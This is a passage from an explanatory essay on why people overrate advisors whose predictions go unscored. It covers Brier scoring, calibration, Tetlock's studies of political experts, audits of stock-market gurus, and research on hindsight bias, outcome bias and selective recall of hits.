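# Why people overrate advisors whose predictions are never scored, and what it means for AI advice

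## What does it take to score an advisor, and what has scoring shown about pundits?

People take advice about the future from newspaper columnists, political analysts, investment newsletters, consultants and, increasingly, AI chatbots. Most of this advice contains predictions, even when nobody labels them that way. A columnist who argues for sanctions is predicting what the sanctions will do, and a strategist who recommends shares expects them to rise. In a few professions, somebody routinely checks such predictions. Weather forecasters, for example, state probabilities and soon learn how they did. Dan Gardner and the psychologist Philip Tetlock rank them among the professionals with the best sense of how much they know in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Cato Unbound, 2011). Pundits, gurus and most consultants give *unscored* advice, meaning that nobody systematically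 compares its predictions with what happened.

An unscored advisor may be excellent. The trouble is that listeners have little to go on except an impression, and impressions can drift away from the facts. *Overrating* means believing an advisor to be more accurate than a complete record would show. As a quantity it is a subtraction:

overrating = believed accuracy − recorded accuracy

If a reader thinks a columnist gets 75% of predictions right, but the columnist's full track record is 55%, the reader overrates the columnist by 20 percentage points. Readers sometimes underrate a columnist, which makes the difference negative. The two percentages can be compared only if they use the same measure and cover the same predictions.

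Four explanations for overrating are common. Hindsight bias makes an outcome look more predictable once it is known. Through selective recall, people remember an advisor's correct predictions and forget the wrong ones. Vague predictions can't be proved wrong, and survivorship bias hides the advisors who failed and disappeared. All four explanations concern what people believe about advisors, but we can't tell whether they rate an advisor too highly without comparing that belief with the advisor's record.

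### What makes a prediction checkable

A checkable prediction has a defined event, a deadline, a probability and a rule for *resolution*, which means deciding whether the event happened. The rule must be set before the outcome is known. "The economy is heading for trouble" has none of these. A checkable version would be "The statistics office will report two consecutive quarters of falling GDP by the end of next year, 70% likely, first published figures to count." The last clause is needed because statistics offices revise their GDP figures, and a revision can remove a recession that the first figures showed.

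Forecasters judge a prediction's wording by the clairvoyance test. The wording passes if someone who could see the future perfectly could tell whether the prediction came true without asking the advisor what it meant.

Many forecasts that look careful are still hard to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives the example of a 1980 forecast that the world's population would grow 55%, from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The event and the date are clear, but the forecast states no margin of error. The true figure was roughly 6.1 billion, so a grader has to decide whether the forecast was close enough. The forecasters also gave no probability, so nobody can tell how confident they were. Even a precise forecast can become uncheckable if the agency that measures the quantity stops measuring it before the deadline, as Open Philanthropy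 also points out.

Advice is also hard to score because much of it is conditional, predicting what will happen if someone adopts a policy. Gardner and Tetlock explain the problem in *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011), a reply to their critics. A grader first has to establish that somebody adopted the policy exactly as the forecaster intended. Governments usually enact something close to it instead, so the forecaster can always say that the condition never held.

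### From single predictions to a score

Once predictions resolve, the usual way to grade them is the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of predictions, pᵢ is the probability the advisor gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens.

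Take ten events, of which six happen, and three advisors who each give the same probability every time.

| Stated probability | Six events that happened | Four that did not | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 × 0.01 = 0.06 | 4 × 0.81 = 3.24 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 6 × 0.16 = 0.96 | 4 × 0.36 = 1.44 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 6 × 0.25 = 1.50 | 4 × 0.25 = 1.00 | 0.25 |

The advisor who said 90% got six events right but scored worse than a coin flip would have, because the score squares each error. The penalty for a miss at 90% is 0.81, more than twice the penalty at 60%, and four such misses outweigh the advantage of very small penalties on six hits. An audience that only counts hits would see no difference between the 90% advisor and the 60% one, since both said "more likely than not" about the same six events.

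*Calibration* is how closely an advisor's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of the events a well-calibrated advisor calls 70% likely, about 70% happen. For an advisor who always states the same probability p, where events happen with frequency f, the Brier score equals (p − f)² + f(1 − f). The first part is the calibration error, which is 0.09 for the bold advisor, 0.01 for the coin and zero for the advisor who said 60%. The second part reflects how uncertain the events were, and is 0.24 for all three.

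Perfect calibration is not worth much by itself. The 60% advisor knew how often events of this kind happen but not which ones would. *Discrimination* is the ability to tell events that will happen from those that won't. A fourth advisor might give 80% to five of the events, of which four happen, and 40% to the other five, of which two happen. This advisor is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.20, and the improvement over the 60% advisor's 0.24 comes entirely from discrimination. Researchers often measure discrimination separately with AUC, the chance that an advisor gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect sorting.

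A score still has to be compared with something. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on contests between human and AI forecasters, points out that getting 100% of questions right is unimpressive if the questions ask whether the sun will come up. So graders compare an advisor with a *baseline*, a simple forecast the advisor must beat to show skill. The baseline can be a coin flip, the past frequency of similar events, a market price, or the assumption that things will stay as they are. The choice matters a lot, because the 60% advisor beats the coin but only ties with anyone who looked up the past frequency.

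Scoring an advisor also takes far more than ten predictions, because someone who answers ten yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin will get six or more right about 38% of the time.

### Tetlock's experts

The largest attempt to score pundits this way is Tetlock's study, which ran for about two decades and was published in 2005 as the book *Expert Political Judgment*. According to Tschoegl and Armstrong's *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (2007), Tetlock recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or giving advice on political and economic trends, and by 2003 he had collected 82,361 forecasts from them. The participants stayed anonymous and made forecasts both inside and outside their specialties.

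Tetlock avoided vague wording by writing the questions himself. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, says experts usually rated three possible outcomes from 0 to 10 for likelihood, with the ratings adding up to 10. A question might ask whether GDP growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above that. This format may also explain why Gardner and Tetlock put the study at some 28,000 predictions when the other figure given is 82,361. A third of 82,361 is about 27,450, so the smaller figure probably counts questions and the larger one counts the separate probabilities.

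The average expert did slightly better than random guessing, which here meant giving each of the three outcomes an equal chance, but slightly worse than a rule that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat everyone. LeCompte writes in a chapter-by-chapter review of the book, *Expert Political Judgment*, that specialists did about as well as "dilettantes", meaning professionals forecasting outside their field. Both groups gave too much probability to change, and the specialists were worse about it. According to a review of *Superforecasting*, the 2015 book by Tetlock and Gardner, about 15% of the events to which experts had given little or no chance happened, and about 27% of their sure things did not.

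The averages didn't show that accuracy varied with the experts' style of thinking. Tetlock sorted the experts using Isaiah Berlin's distinction between the fox, who knows many things, and the hedgehog, who knows one big thing. Hedgehogs applied a favorite theory everywhere and were quick to call outcomes certain or impossible, while foxes drew on many sources and hedged. Hedgehogs did clearly worse than random guessing, but foxes beat it and sometimes beat the extrapolation rule, though not by much. Politics, qualifications and access to classified information made no such difference.

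The two groups also differed in how far they revised their views after an outcome. LeCompte reports these revisions as a share of what Bayes' theorem (the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence) required, given the experts' own earlier statements. When the forecast had been wrong, hedgehogs made 19% of the required revision and foxes 59%. When it had been right, hedgehogs made 80% and foxes 60%. Hedgehogs took much more credit for their successes than blame for their failures, which is some reason to doubt that unscored advisors will correct themselves.

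LeCompte reports that overconfidence rose with prominence in the media. Swedroe's *Foxes More Right Than Hedgehogs* goes further, reporting that fame correlated negatively with accuracy and that the most famous forecasters did worst. Swedroe also calls fame the only predictor of accuracy, which cannot be right given the gap between foxes and hedgehogs, but the negative relationship is consistent with Tetlock's own account. *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the opening chapter of his book, describes an inverse relationship between the signs of good judgment and the qualities the media prize in pundits. The likely reason is that two hedgehogs on opposite sides make a livelier television debate than two foxes who agree that the answer depends on circumstances.

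We can't tell from this correlation whether producers pick overconfident people or attention makes people overconfident. Either way, the better-known experts in Tetlock's sample tended to be less accurate, so anyone who took a familiar face as a sign of accuracy would have been misled.

### Stock-market gurus

Tetlock's participants answered a researcher's questions in private. Someone auditing what advisors tell the public has to score the statements as they were made. Stock market forecasts suit this kind of audit because the outcome is a published number.

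The investment-research firm CXO Advisory collected 6,582 public forecasts about the US stock market for *Guru Grades*, made by 68 experts between the end of 1998 and 2012. It compared each forecast with the return of the S&P 500 index over the period the forecast seemed to cover, and adjusted for the market's usual rise. Stocks normally gain about 4% in six months, so if an expert was bullish for the next six months and the index rose only 1%, the forecast counted as wrong. Overall, 46.9% of the forecasts were right. Individual experts' accuracy ranged from 20.8%, on 24 forecasts, to 68.2%, on 44.

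CXO Advisory has since begun a new audit of predictions made from 2022 on. As of December 2, 2026, its *Guru Grades* (2026) had counted 1,222 predictions, and 42% were right. Someone who said "stocks will go higher" on the same dates would have been right 62% of the time.

The gurus' 42% is about what a coin flipper would have scored under these rules. A permanent bull was right 62% of the time and a permanent bear 23%, so choosing between the two at random would have been right about 42% of the time, not 50%. In the published records of the 21 gurus with enough predictions for a grade, about 47% of the calls were bullish. The same mix of bullish and bearish calls, spread over the dates at random, would have been right about 41% of the time, which matches these gurus' actual accuracy. As a group, they showed no sign of knowing *when* to be bullish. A good part of the difference in accuracy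 between gurus also reflects who was usually optimistic while the market rose.

This record is weaker than Tetlock's. The gurus rarely gave probabilities, so the graders could only mark calls right or wrong, and nobody can compute a Brier score or check calibration from the results. Successive forecasts by the same guru also overlap in time, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of forecasts.

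### Objections to the audits

The economist Bryan Caplan admires Tetlock's book but thinks it underrates experts. In Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock*, he notes that Tetlock's questions had to pass a "don't bother me too often with dumb questions" test, which excluded the questions on which specialists agree and would have been right. Bet On It's *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert* adds that the format made random guessing look better than it is. Tetlock divided the possibilities into three reasonable ranges, so a random guesser couldn't pick the absurd answers that experts would have ruled out unaided. Caplan also notes that in the study's one comparison with laypeople, Berkeley psychology undergraduates did far worse than the experts, and worse than chance.

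Caplan is right about the limits of the results. They don't count against economists on settled economics or doctors on settled medicine, and they don't support the idea that anyone's guess is as good as an expert's. But his objection is weaker against the other comparisons. The specialists, the dilettantes and the extrapolation rule were all scored on the same questions, so the difficulty of the questions cannot explain why the specialists did no better. People also mostly turn to pundits for contested questions, because they don't need a columnist to predict what everyone in the field already expects.

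A later study, *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), gives Caplan some further support. It examined expert judgments from 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in national borders. On the 25-year nuclear forecasts, according to *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, specialists reached an AUC of 0.97 against 0.89 for generalists, and their lead had grown with the length of the forecast. Both scores are very high, which seems at odds with Tetlock's remark, in a talk published by Edge (2015), that at five years out hardly anyone does appreciably better than the chimp. This is partly because the later study deliberately chose slow-moving variables, and the researchers suspect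 that most of the questions were easy. AUC also measures only how well forecasters rank cases, so an expert can score well while giving every country a probability that is far too high. Still, expertise seems to help in some domains and not in others, and listeners can find out which only if the forecasts are scored.

Complaints about grading are harder to dismiss in the guru audits than in Tetlock's work. CXO Advisory left out forecasts that were too vague to grade or that depended on conditions other than market returns. These exclusions are sensible, but they mean the 46.9% covers only the gurus' clearer forecasts. The firm concedes that grading those took judgment and that some animus toward gurus may have influenced the grades. It also publishes the individual grades and links to several gurus' objections, so readers can check the grading themselves.

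Bailey, Borwein and colleagues reanalyzed the same data in *Do Financial Gurus Produce Reliable Forecasts?* They gave each forecast a weight from 0.25 to 1 for how far ahead it looked, then multiplied it by 0.5 or 1 for how specific it was. A remark that the market will be volatile in the next few days then counts for an eighth as much as a specific forecast about next year. If vague, short-term remarks had been lowering good forecasters' scores, most of them should have improved, but only 36.76% did. The test is limited because a program assigned the weights by keyword, and the researchers kept CXO Advisory's verdicts on which forecasts were right, along with any bias in them.

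Some of Tetlock's experts defended their records by saying that they had nearly been right, had been right too early, or had made a bold call that deserved extra credit. Tetlock adjusted the scores for each of these defenses, and LeCompte summarizes the results. Extra credit for bold hits didn't make up for the hedgehogs' bold misses. Allowing for the difficulty of the questions helped both groups, so hedgehogs did not catch up. Credit for near misses narrowed the gap, because hedgehogs had more misses to excuse, but closing it took an implausibly large amount.

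Other critics argue that accuracy is the wrong thing to ask for. Bueno de Mesquita (2010), a political scientist who forecasts with game theory, finds the results unsurprising because he thinks expertise means knowing an unusual number of facts, not turning them into predictions. Tschoegl and Armstrong go further and defend the hedgehogs. Tschoegl spent six years in Tokyo forecasting the Japanese economy for a bank's fund-manager clients, and noticed that they consulted several forecasters to learn the range of possibilities as well as the likeliest outcome. A hedgehog who drifted toward the consensus would be no use to such a client. As a rule of thumb, they suggest talking to four foxes, one pessimistic hedgehog and one optimistic one, then taking the average and spread of their forecasts.

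This is a good reason to listen to hedgehogs, but not to believe them. The fund managers apparently didn't believe them. They used each extreme forecast as one of six inputs.

### Inaccurate advisors and inattentive audiences

The fund managers show why an audit of advisors cannot by itself establish that people overrate them. People overrate an advisor when they expect more accuracy than the advisor's record shows, and an audit measures only the record. If everyone who listens to a bad forecaster already expects bad forecasts, they are not overrating that forecaster.

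People sometimes rely on forecasts they don't trust, as a story told by Gardner and Tetlock shows, although they use it for another purpose. During the Second World War the future Nobel laureate Kenneth Arrow, then a young statistician, found that the army's month-long weather forecasts were worthless and warned his superiors not to use them. The reply was that "the Commanding General is well aware the forecasts are no good" but needed them for planning. Robin Hanson, in Cato Unbound's *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* (2011), suspects that this is common, and that people often want predictions in order to side with an ideology or show authority. If Hanson is right, predictions go unscored more from a lack of interest in their accuracy than by mistake.

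Gardner and Tetlock lean toward the opposite view. They argue that star pundits avoid open contests because even a decent score would spoil their followers' idealized image of them. LeCompte says audiences rely on affiliation, fame and a detailed story because they can't check the forecasts. Both accounts are plausible, but neither measures what audiences believe.

There is good evidence that advisors are often inaccurate on contested questions when they are compared with a sensible baseline. That evidence doesn't show that audiences fail to notice. To test that, researchers have to ask people how accurate they think an advisor is, or measure how far they follow the advice, and compare the result with the advisor's record.

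## Does hindsight make us think too well of advisors, or too badly?

Listeners usually judge a prediction after they know the outcome, when hindsight bias makes that outcome look more predictable than it was. *Hindsight Bias*, a review by Roese and Vohs (2012), gives the example of a voter who thought in August 2008 that Barack Obama had about a 60% chance of becoming president. After Obama won, the voter decided that the chance in August must have been at least 80%.

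Hindsight could make a pundit look better. Someone who heard "Obama might well win" in August could remember it in November as a confident call. But hindsight could also hurt the pundit. Once the result looks obvious, people might give little credit for predicting it and see missing it as incompetence.

Roese and Vohs split hindsight bias into three levels. Memory distortion means misremembering an earlier judgment ("I said it would happen"). Inevitability is the belief that the event had to happen, and foreseeability is the belief that one could have seen it coming. Memory distortion should raise an advisor's standing if listeners misremember the advisor's forecast as they do their own, but a sense that anyone could have foreseen the event should mostly lower it.

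### How people remember their own forecasts

The first study of how people remember their own forecasts used President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked students at two Israeli universities to estimate the probability of fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. Some time after the trips, they unexpectedly asked 119 of these students to recall their estimates, or to reconstruct any they had forgotten. The students then marked which outcomes they believed had occurred.

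Fischhoff and Beyth counted a student as biased if more of the student's recalled probabilities had moved toward the outcome than away from it. When students recalled their forecasts after two weeks, 67% were biased about events they believed had happened. After three to six months, 84% were. The bias was weaker for events they believed had not happened, with 64% of students biased after two weeks and 51%, about what chance would produce, after three to six months.

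The researchers also fitted straight lines to the median recalled probabilities. For an original forecast of x percent, the recalled forecast was about 54 + 0.37x if the student believed the event had happened, and 7 + 0.63x if not. Some values from these lines:

| Original forecast | Recalled, if the event happened | Recalled, if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58% | 13% |
| 40% | 69% | 32% |
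| 70% | 80% | 51% |
| 90% | 87% | 64% |

People's memories of forecasts changed most when the forecast was cautious and the event then happened. A forecast of 90% had little room to rise, and people even remembered it as slightly lower.

These distortions would make a forecaster's remembered score much better than the real one. Someone who gives 40% to each of ten events, four of which happen, earns a Brier score of 0.24. If that person remembers giving 69% to the four that happened and 32% to the other six, the score improves to 0.10. The calculation is rough because it treats a group's medians as one person's memory, but it shows how forecasters can remember a mediocre record as a good one.

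*Forecasting tournaments* (2014) reports that *Expert Political Judgment* found hindsight bias among Tetlock's experts too. Collins adds that the foxes were less prone to it than the hedgehogs.

### What others could have known

Fischhoff's other well-known experiment did not depend on memory. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) gave people a 150-word account of the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. They judged the probability of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a final sentence saying how the war had ended, and each group was told a different outcome. The group that was told no outcome put the probability of a British victory at 33.8%, and the group that was told the British had won put it at 57.2%.

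That rise of 23.4 points is the largest of the 24 that Fischhoff measured, using the Gurkha war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. The smallest was 3.6 points and the mean was 10.8. The probabilities of the four possible outcomes added up to 100%, so they averaged 25%, and knowing that an outcome had happened raised its perceived probability to about 36% on average. When Fischhoff says that reporting an outcome roughly doubles its perceived likelihood, he means its odds, which rise proportionally faster than its probability.

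Asking people to ignore the outcome barely helped. When Fischhoff told new participants to answer as they would have without knowing what happened, the average rise was still 9.2 points. In a third experiment, he asked people to guess the answers of other students who hadn't known the outcome. For 14 of 16 outcomes, people who knew what had happened gave a higher probability than people who didn't, and the average difference across all 16 was 8.7 points. This experiment is the closest to judging an advisor, because people overestimated what someone else could see in advance.

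FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three recent attempts to repeat the 1975 study, of which one succeeded and two failed. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the "answer as if you didn't know" experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations (d = 0.60). At that size, if you picked at random one person who knew the outcome and one who didn't, the one who knew would give it the higher probability about two times in three. The two failed attempts, by Pinto (2024) and by Seda and colleagues (2025), also looked at depressive symptoms. Seda and colleagues concluded that Fischhoff's experiment replicates poorly.

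Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found hindsight bias both in people's memory of their own earlier answers and in comparisons between groups, so the effect doesn't depend on one study design. It seems to be real, but usually smaller than the Gurkha figures suggest.

### Heuer's analysts, consumers and overseers

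Richards Heuer, a veteran CIA officer, noticed that hindsight bias has different effects depending on who is looking back. In a chapter of a book published by the CIA (1999), he distinguishes between the analyst who wrote an intelligence estimate, the consumer who read it, and the overseer who investigates after something goes wrong.

Analysts overrate their own past estimates, and Heuer's evidence for this is Fischhoff and Beyth's Nixon study. He writes that the bias grew with time both for events that happened and for events that didn't, but the study's figures support this only for events that happened.

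Readers of intelligence reports underrate how much the reports taught them. Heuer cites experiments by Fischhoff in which some 320 people answered 75 factual questions from almanacs and encyclopedias. One group then received 25 new questions with the correct answers marked, and had to respond as if they hadn't seen the answers. On 19 of the 25 questions in one run, and 20 of 25 in another, they gave the correct answer a higher probability than people who hadn't seen it could be expected to give. A reader who likewise overestimates what they would have known without a report will feel that it added little.

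This makes the report seem less useful, which is different from making it seem less accurate. A reader can believe every word and still think the report contained nothing new. So the reader isn't underrating the report in the strict sense, but does have less reason to ask for the next one.

Overseers blame analysts for missing things that nobody could have foreseen. Heuer uses the Gurkha experiment to explain why. An investigator who knows how events ended is in the same position as the participants who were told the outcome. Roese and Vohs describe the same problem in malpractice suits, where a doctor who has seen a tumor on a recent X-ray testifies that a colleague should have spotted it on an earlier one, even though the earlier one looks normal to the unaided eye.

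Bernstein et al. (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias*, see hindsight bias in an Italian court's 2012 conviction of a group of scientists and a former official over their assessment of earthquake risk before the L'Aquila disaster. An appeals court later acquitted the scientists. Hindsight may not explain the whole case, because prosecutors accused the group of falsely reassuring residents, which is a different charge from failing to predict an earthquake.

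Hindsight therefore lowers an advisor's standing in two of Heuer's three roles, and in the third it raises the advisor's opinion of himself. Clients can still pick up that opinion from him. An advisor who said 40% but sincerely remembers saying 69% will tell clients 69%, and they can't correct him unless they kept a note of the original forecast.

Heuer's evidence came mostly from students. He tried to repeat the memory experiment with a few intelligence analysts who had given numerical estimates, and reports that the results leaned the same way but were not clear-cut. He was pessimistic about curing the bias because people still showed it after researchers had warned them about it. Salmen and colleagues give some reason to doubt that it is so fixed, since the probabilities people gave in their study came down again when they were told to judge with foresight after being told to judge with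 hindsight.

Heuer did think one exercise might help. An overseer imagines the opposite outcome and asks whether it would also have looked predictable from the information available at the time. If so, the evidence didn't point clearly either way, and the analyst deserves less blame.

### Hindsight and delegation

People who feel they knew the answer all along have less reason to let someone else decide. In *On the Failure of Hindsight-Biased Principals to Delegate Optimally*, Danz, Kübler and colleagues (2015) tested whether this changes behavior in an online experiment during the 2010 football World Cup. Participants predicted World Cup outcomes and later had to recall their predictions, which allowed the researchers to measure each person's hindsight bias. They also played a delegation game, in which they chose whether to hand a task to someone else. Participants with hindsight bias failed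 to delegate optimally more often than those without it.

The error seems to have been delegating too little. *Verzerrter Rückspiegel* ("distorted rear-view mirror", 2010), an article in the magazine of the Berlin research institute WZB, apparently summarizes the same project. It describes managers with hindsight bias who misjudge their employees' performance and delegate certain tasks less often than they should. The title of an earlier version of the paper, *I'll do it by myself as I knew it all along* (Danz, Hüber and colleagues, 2013), fits that reading.

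The World Cup experiment measured hindsight bias without causing it, so the biased participants may have differed from the rest in other ways. In a later experiment, Danz (2020, *Never underestimate your opponent*) dealt with this problem by controlling which participants had after-the-fact information when they looked at their competitors' past performance. Hindsight bias led people to overestimate themselves relative to others and made them too willing to compete.

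Neither experiment involved a pundit or a forecast offered as advice. But they suggest that hindsight can reduce *reliance*, meaning how closely people's decisions follow an advisor, by raising people's opinion of their own foresight. A listener may judge an advisor's accuracy correctly and still take too little advice, because they think they can predict just as well.

### Outcome bias

Hindsight bias is easy to confuse with *outcome bias*, which is judging a decision or forecast by how things turned out instead of by what anyone could know at the time. Baron and Hershey published the standard experiment demonstrating outcome bias in 1988, and Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated it with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023). Participants read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition who could have an operation. It would relieve his pain and raise his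 life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Versions of the story differed only in whether the physician or the patient decided to go ahead, and in whether the operation succeeded or failed.

Participants in the replication rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). When the physician decided, the average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient decided, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. These differences are 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in Baron and Hershey's original study, which had only 20 participants. The original may have understated the bias, because each participant saw both outcomes and some remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. Even participants in the replication who said that outcomes shouldn't count rated the successful decisions higher.

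Everyone in this experiment saw the 8% risk and had to answer a question about it before continuing. Hindsight bias would change how likely the patient's death seemed to have been, whereas outcome bias changes the grade people give even when they can see the odds.

More information about a decision doesn't reliably prevent outcome bias. In *Understanding Outcome Bias* (Brownback and Kuhn, 2019), principals judged an agent's effort, which they could observe perfectly, yet luck still influenced their judgments. Having independent third parties judge instead didn't solve the problem, and principals who could avoid the misleading information about luck didn't do so.

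Outcome bias can make people trust lucky advisors too much and unlucky ones too little. Aiyer and colleagues had no group that judged the decision without learning the outcome, so their results don't show how much of the gap came from praise for success and how much from blame for failure. Either way, an advisor who recommends things that usually work, as this operation does, will get the higher rating most of the time.

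Judging advisors by results can be reasonable, since a track record consists of results, but a single result is weak evidence. Suppose a listener thinks an advisor is equally likely to be a skilled forecaster, who is right 70% of the time, or a guesser, who is right 50% of the time. After one correct call, the probability that the advisor is skilled should rise only from 50% to 58%.

### Does a 40% forecast turn into a firm call?

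The usual argument that hindsight inflates trust in pundits assumes that listeners misremember forecasts. If an advisor gives a 40% chance of a recession and the recession comes, the listener remembers the advisor as having predicted it. On Fischhoff and Beyth's line, the listener would remember the 40% as 69%, and so would think the advisor had called a recession more likely than not.

This step is an inference, because neither group of participants had to remember what a particular advisor had told them. Fischhoff and Beyth's students recalled their own forecasts, and participants in the Gurkha experiments guessed what uninformed people would have thought. A direct test would give listeners an advisor's numerical forecast, tell only some of them what happened, and later ask everyone to recall the number.

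There are reasons to expect that such a test would find the effect. Fischhoff's third experiment showed that people credit uninformed strangers with too much foresight. People also don't seem to need to have made a forecast themselves to show the bias. When Fischhoff and Beyth asked students who had given no probabilities before the trips to reconstruct what they would have said, their answers showed much the same bias. Listeners probably also remember an advisor's exact words less well than their own, which leaves them more to reconstruct, especially when the advisor's remark was vague.

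On the other hand, remembering one's own earlier impression and estimating the impression of someone less informed may depend on different mechanisms. Higham et al. reached this conclusion in *Auditory Hindsight Bias* after studying people who judged how intelligible a signal was once they had learned its content. Recalling an advisor's forecast is not quite either task.

Roese and Vohs trace part of hindsight bias to people's need to see the world as orderly and predictable, and to avoid blame. A listener with those motives may well credit themselves ("I knew there would be a recession") and not the advisor.

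### When the net effect is positive

Even if listeners misremember advisors' forecasts as they misremember their own, an advisor's reputation may not gain, because hindsight also changes what everyone else seems to have known. Suppose an advisor puts the chance of a recession at 40% when general opinion puts it at 30%, and the recession comes. The advisor's Brier penalty is 0.36 and general opinion's is 0.49, so the advisor has a real advantage of 0.13. The table applies Fischhoff and Beyth's line to one or both forecasts. It's an illustration, since nobody fitted that line to memories of advisors or of general opinion.

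| What hindsight distorts | Advisor seems to have said | General opinion seems to have been | Advisor's apparent advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 30% | 0.13 |
| Only the advisor's forecast | 69% | 30% | 0.39 |
| Only general opinion | 40% | 65% | −0.24 |
| Both | 69% | 65% | 0.03 |

If hindsight distorts both the listener's memory of the forecast and their sense of how foreseeable the recession was, they overrate the advisor's accuracy but underrate the advisor's skill. They overrate accuracy because the forecast they remember would have a penalty of about 0.10, when the actual penalty was 0.36. They underrate skill because the recession now looks like something everyone expected. The listener overrates both only if they remember a firmer forecast but still think the recession was hard to foresee.

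Hindsight can distort people's memory of a forecast without making the outcome seem more foreseeable. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants' memories of their own expectations shifted toward the outcome by 7.2 points, but their ratings of how foreseeable and inevitable it was fell by 12.6 and 8.5 points after they learned it. If listeners treat an advisor's forecasts the same way, a partly correct forecast would help the advisor's reputation most when the event still surprises them.

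A written forecast removes much of the benefit an advisor gets from hindsight. An overseer who can read that an analyst gave an attack a 10% chance won't remember the estimate as higher, but may still think anyone could have foreseen the attack. Intelligence analysts put their estimates in writing and face inquiries mainly after failures, so hindsight should usually count against them. A television pundit who called a crash "a real possibility" benefits more if the crash comes, provided that viewers remember the remark and don't have the transcript.

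## Do people remember the hits and forget the misses?

Hindsight can make a forecast look better only if listeners still remember it, and they forget most of what advisors tell them. If they forget the misses faster than the hits, the advisor's record will look better than it is, even if they recall word for word the predictions they do remember. According to the St. Louis Beacon's *Just how good are the odds-makers?* (2010), the mathematician John Allen Paulos calls this the "Jeane Dixon effect", after an American astrologer who became famous for predicting President Kennedy's assassination.

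People can remember an advisor's hits and forget the misses even if they don't favor the advisor. Suppose a commentator predicts that a major bank will fail but gives no deadline. If one fails, the news reminds people of the prediction, and the commentator probably will too. If none fails, no event reminds them of it. Without a deadline, the prediction is never proved false, and people forget it while it could still come true.

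### One-sided and two-sided events

People notice a two-sided event however it turns out. Someone who bets on a football match, for example, notices a loss as well as a win. People notice a one-sided event only if it turns out one way, which may be why they keep believing that it always rains after they wash the car. Madey and Gilovich (1993), in *Effect of Temporal Focus on the Recall of Expectancy-Consistent and Expectancy-Inconsistent Information*, tested whether knowing when to expect an event changes which outcomes people remember.

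Participants read what looked like a student's dream diary, along with her account of each day. Some events fulfilled a dream and others contradicted it. In one entry the student had "an ominous dream of terrible failure". She then asked a man out, and he flatly refused in the fulfilled version and said yes in the other. After a short distracting task, participants wrote down as many pairs of dreams and events as they could. They remembered two or three times as many fulfilled dreams as unfulfilled ones.

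Participants recalled hits and misses more evenly when they knew when the relevant events were likely to occur. The last of the four experiments also measured how long people spent processing each event. They spent longer on events that confirmed the expectation when they had no date, but divided their time more evenly when they had one. So at least part of the bias seems to arise when people first encounter an event, because they barely take in a miss they weren't looking for. The results suggest that knowing the date reduces the bias, but not that it eliminates it.

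In *Psychological factors in precognitive dream experiences*, Watt, Ashley and colleagues (2014) repeated the diary experiment with 85 people, using almost the same text. Four of the diary's eight dreams came true. Pilot work had checked that the events that fulfilled a dream and those that did not were equally vivid and memorable. After five minutes of an unrelated word game, participants recalled on average 2.09 of the four fulfilled dreams and 0.86 of the four unfulfilled ones. Someone judging the dreamer only by the dreams recalled would conclude that about 71% came true, when in fact 50% did.

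People who believed in the paranormal did not show more of this bias than skeptics, although Watt and colleagues had expected them to. The third of the sample with the strongest beliefs recalled an average of 1.82 fulfilled dreams and 0.64 unfulfilled ones, while the most skeptical third recalled 2.11 and 0.71. In a second study, stronger believers were better at finding links between dreams and news articles that the researchers had paired at random. Believers may therefore count more hits to begin with, even though they forget misses no more readily than skeptics do.

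These experiments don't closely resemble real advice. Watt and colleagues tested memory after minutes, not months, and didn't ask participants how well they thought the dreamer could predict events. They also told participants to consider how each dream related to the day's events. Television viewers get no such instruction, so they may well overlook more misses than the participants did.

Writing predictions down beforehand gives some idea of how much memory inflates the number of apparent hits. Watt and colleagues cite a survey in which about a third of people reported precognitive experiences. In 1933, a researcher named Besterman asked people to record their dreams on waking and post him a copy. Only two of the 265 dreams recorded over eight weeks looked even moderately precognitive. In another series, 12 of 148 dreams seemed to match later events, two of them well.

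### How a 30% record comes to feel like 53%

Suppose an advisor makes 20 predictions and gets 6 right. Listeners recall 80% of the hits and 30% of the misses (both rates are made up for illustration). They remember 4.8 hits and 4.2 misses, so a record of 30% feels like 53%. In general, if a is the advisor's actual accuracy, h the share of hits that listeners recall and m the share of misses:

remembered accuracy = ha / (ha + m(1 − a))

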